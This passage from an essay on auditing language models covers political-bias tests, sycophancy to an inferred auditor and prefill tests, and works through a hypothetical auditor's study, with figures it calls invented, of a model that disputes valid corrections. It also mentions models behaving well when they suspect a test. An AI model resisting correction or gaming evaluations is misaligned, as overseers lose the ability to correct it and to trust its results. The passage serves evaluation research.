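Tests may also agree because a model guesses who would give it a political questionnaire and answers to suit that person, as *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues. If every questionnaire suggests the same kind of asker, the results will agree even if the model has no settled position. All six models in the study leaned left on three questionnaires with the standard prompt. To test this explanation, the researchers also had the user identify as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican.

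Researchers have begun to measure how stable a model's answers are across prompts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests a model's stance toward the same politician's post with five direct questions and two open-ended tasks. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares requests built from templates with requests written by a language model. GPT-5.4 mini refused 5% of the templated requests and 2% of the model-written ones, and the study links this difference to the templates' more leading wording.

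In *Utility Engineering* (2025), a well-known case for coherent preferences, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. A single scale of utilities predicted the choices, and did so better for larger models. This is good evidence that something stable produces the choices, but a well-written fictional character would also choose consistently, so coherence doesn't settle whose preferences they are. The models were also forced to choose, which can make them appear to care about differences they would normally ignore. A stronger test would check whether the fitted utilities predict what a model does when nobody asks it to choose.

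A forced opening constrains a model more than the instructions in most of these surveys do. Two versions of GPT-4 almost never picked an option when Röttger and colleagues' prompts demanded one. A forced opening is already part of the model's answer, so the model has to continue from it, although it can still reverse course afterwards.

### Checking one confession

Suppose a user points out a mistake in a spreadsheet formula, and an auditor forces the assistant's reply to begin by saying that it dislikes being corrected. The model continues that users are pedantic and should trust it more. This could reflect a disposition to resist correction, or the model could be writing what any resentful speaker would say next.

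The auditor runs several further tests on this model and on a matched model, which had the same training except for the data suspected of causing the problem. The results, also invented, come from 500 replies per model in each test:

| Test | Tested model | Matched model |
|---|---|---|
| Complains after an opening that states dislike | 92% | 90% |
| Complains after an opening that welcomes correction | 5% | 4% |
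| Complains after a neutral opening | 22% | 6% |
| Still complains after a chance to retract | 15% | 2% |
| Disputes a valid correction, with no forced opening | 9% | 3% |

The first row shows that the original confession provided almost no evidence. A model without the suspected training complains almost as often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The comparison would be weaker with a base model, because it lacks the assistant's character.

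In the second row, the auditor reverses the opening to see how closely the model follows it. Both models follow it almost completely, whether it is complaining or friendly. If the tested model had kept complaining after a friendly opening and the matched model had not, that would have suggested a real tendency. The auditor needs to try both openings because complaints about being corrected may be common in ordinary text.

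A neutral opening, such as "When someone corrects me, I", leaves the attitude for the model to supply. A resentful character and the usual assistant should be about equally likely to write it, so that, by Bayes' rule, the opening isn't evidence for either one. The auditor can test this by showing the opening to an unrelated model and asking it to guess the attitude that follows, and should discard openings that make the answer easy to guess. Wang and colleagues used a similar test for the opposite purpose in their study of prefill awareness. They wanted texts that clearly argued for one side, so they kept only inserted texts from which Claude Haiku 4.5 could predict the intended choice.

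The 22% would be less convincing if it came from only one wording of the neutral opening. The auditor should reword that opening several times and report every result, since a disposition should survive a change of phrasing. If five versions give between 18% and 26%, the wording probably isn't responsible. If one gives 90% and the rest about 5%, that version probably suggests a particular kind of speaker. The auditor can also shorten the leading opening one word at a time. If complaints are common only in the versions that include the word "dislike", the attitude came from the auditor's wording.

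A model whose forced opening stops mid-sentence may finish the sentence just to stay grammatical, so the auditor should give it a chance to retract the statement, either by letting the reply continue for several paragraphs or by having the user ask for a final view. Asking may itself suggest that something was wrong, so the auditor should also ask after friendly replies and count how many the model retracts. A retraction doesn't prove that the first statement was false, because training may have taught the model to withdraw such remarks. In this case the tested model stands by its complaint much more often than the matched model.

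The last row is the most important because it uses no opening. If the model has a problem with correction, this should affect how it responds when a user corrects it, and it does dispute valid corrections three times as often as the matched model. If the rates had been equal, the complaints would look like something the model says after certain openings, without much effect on its work. But equal rates could also mean that the auditor tested the wrong situations, or that the model behaves well when it suspects a test.

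These results support the claim that the model resists valid corrections to spreadsheets more than it should, but they don't establish that it dislikes being corrected. It might be overconfident about formulas, or its training might have rewarded standing firm against users who were wrong. The auditor could distinguish these explanations by varying the situation. An overconfident model should accept the correction once it sees the formula fail. A model that dislikes being corrected should also prefer tasks that nobody will review, which the auditor could test with a coin flip like the one Marks and colleagues used.

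Suppose instead that only the leading opening had produced complaints, and the auditor concluded that a resentful character was speaking. That character could still matter to users. In the calculation at the start of this section, the hostile character had a probability of 1% before any forcing, which would mean one hostile reply in every 100. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model playing a character with a drive to survive could do as much harm as a person with that drive, if it can send email or spend money. Marks and colleagues describe research in which emotional conversations moved models away from their usual assistant character. The auditor should therefore sample unforced replies late in long, heated conversations, where the resentful character is most likely to appear.
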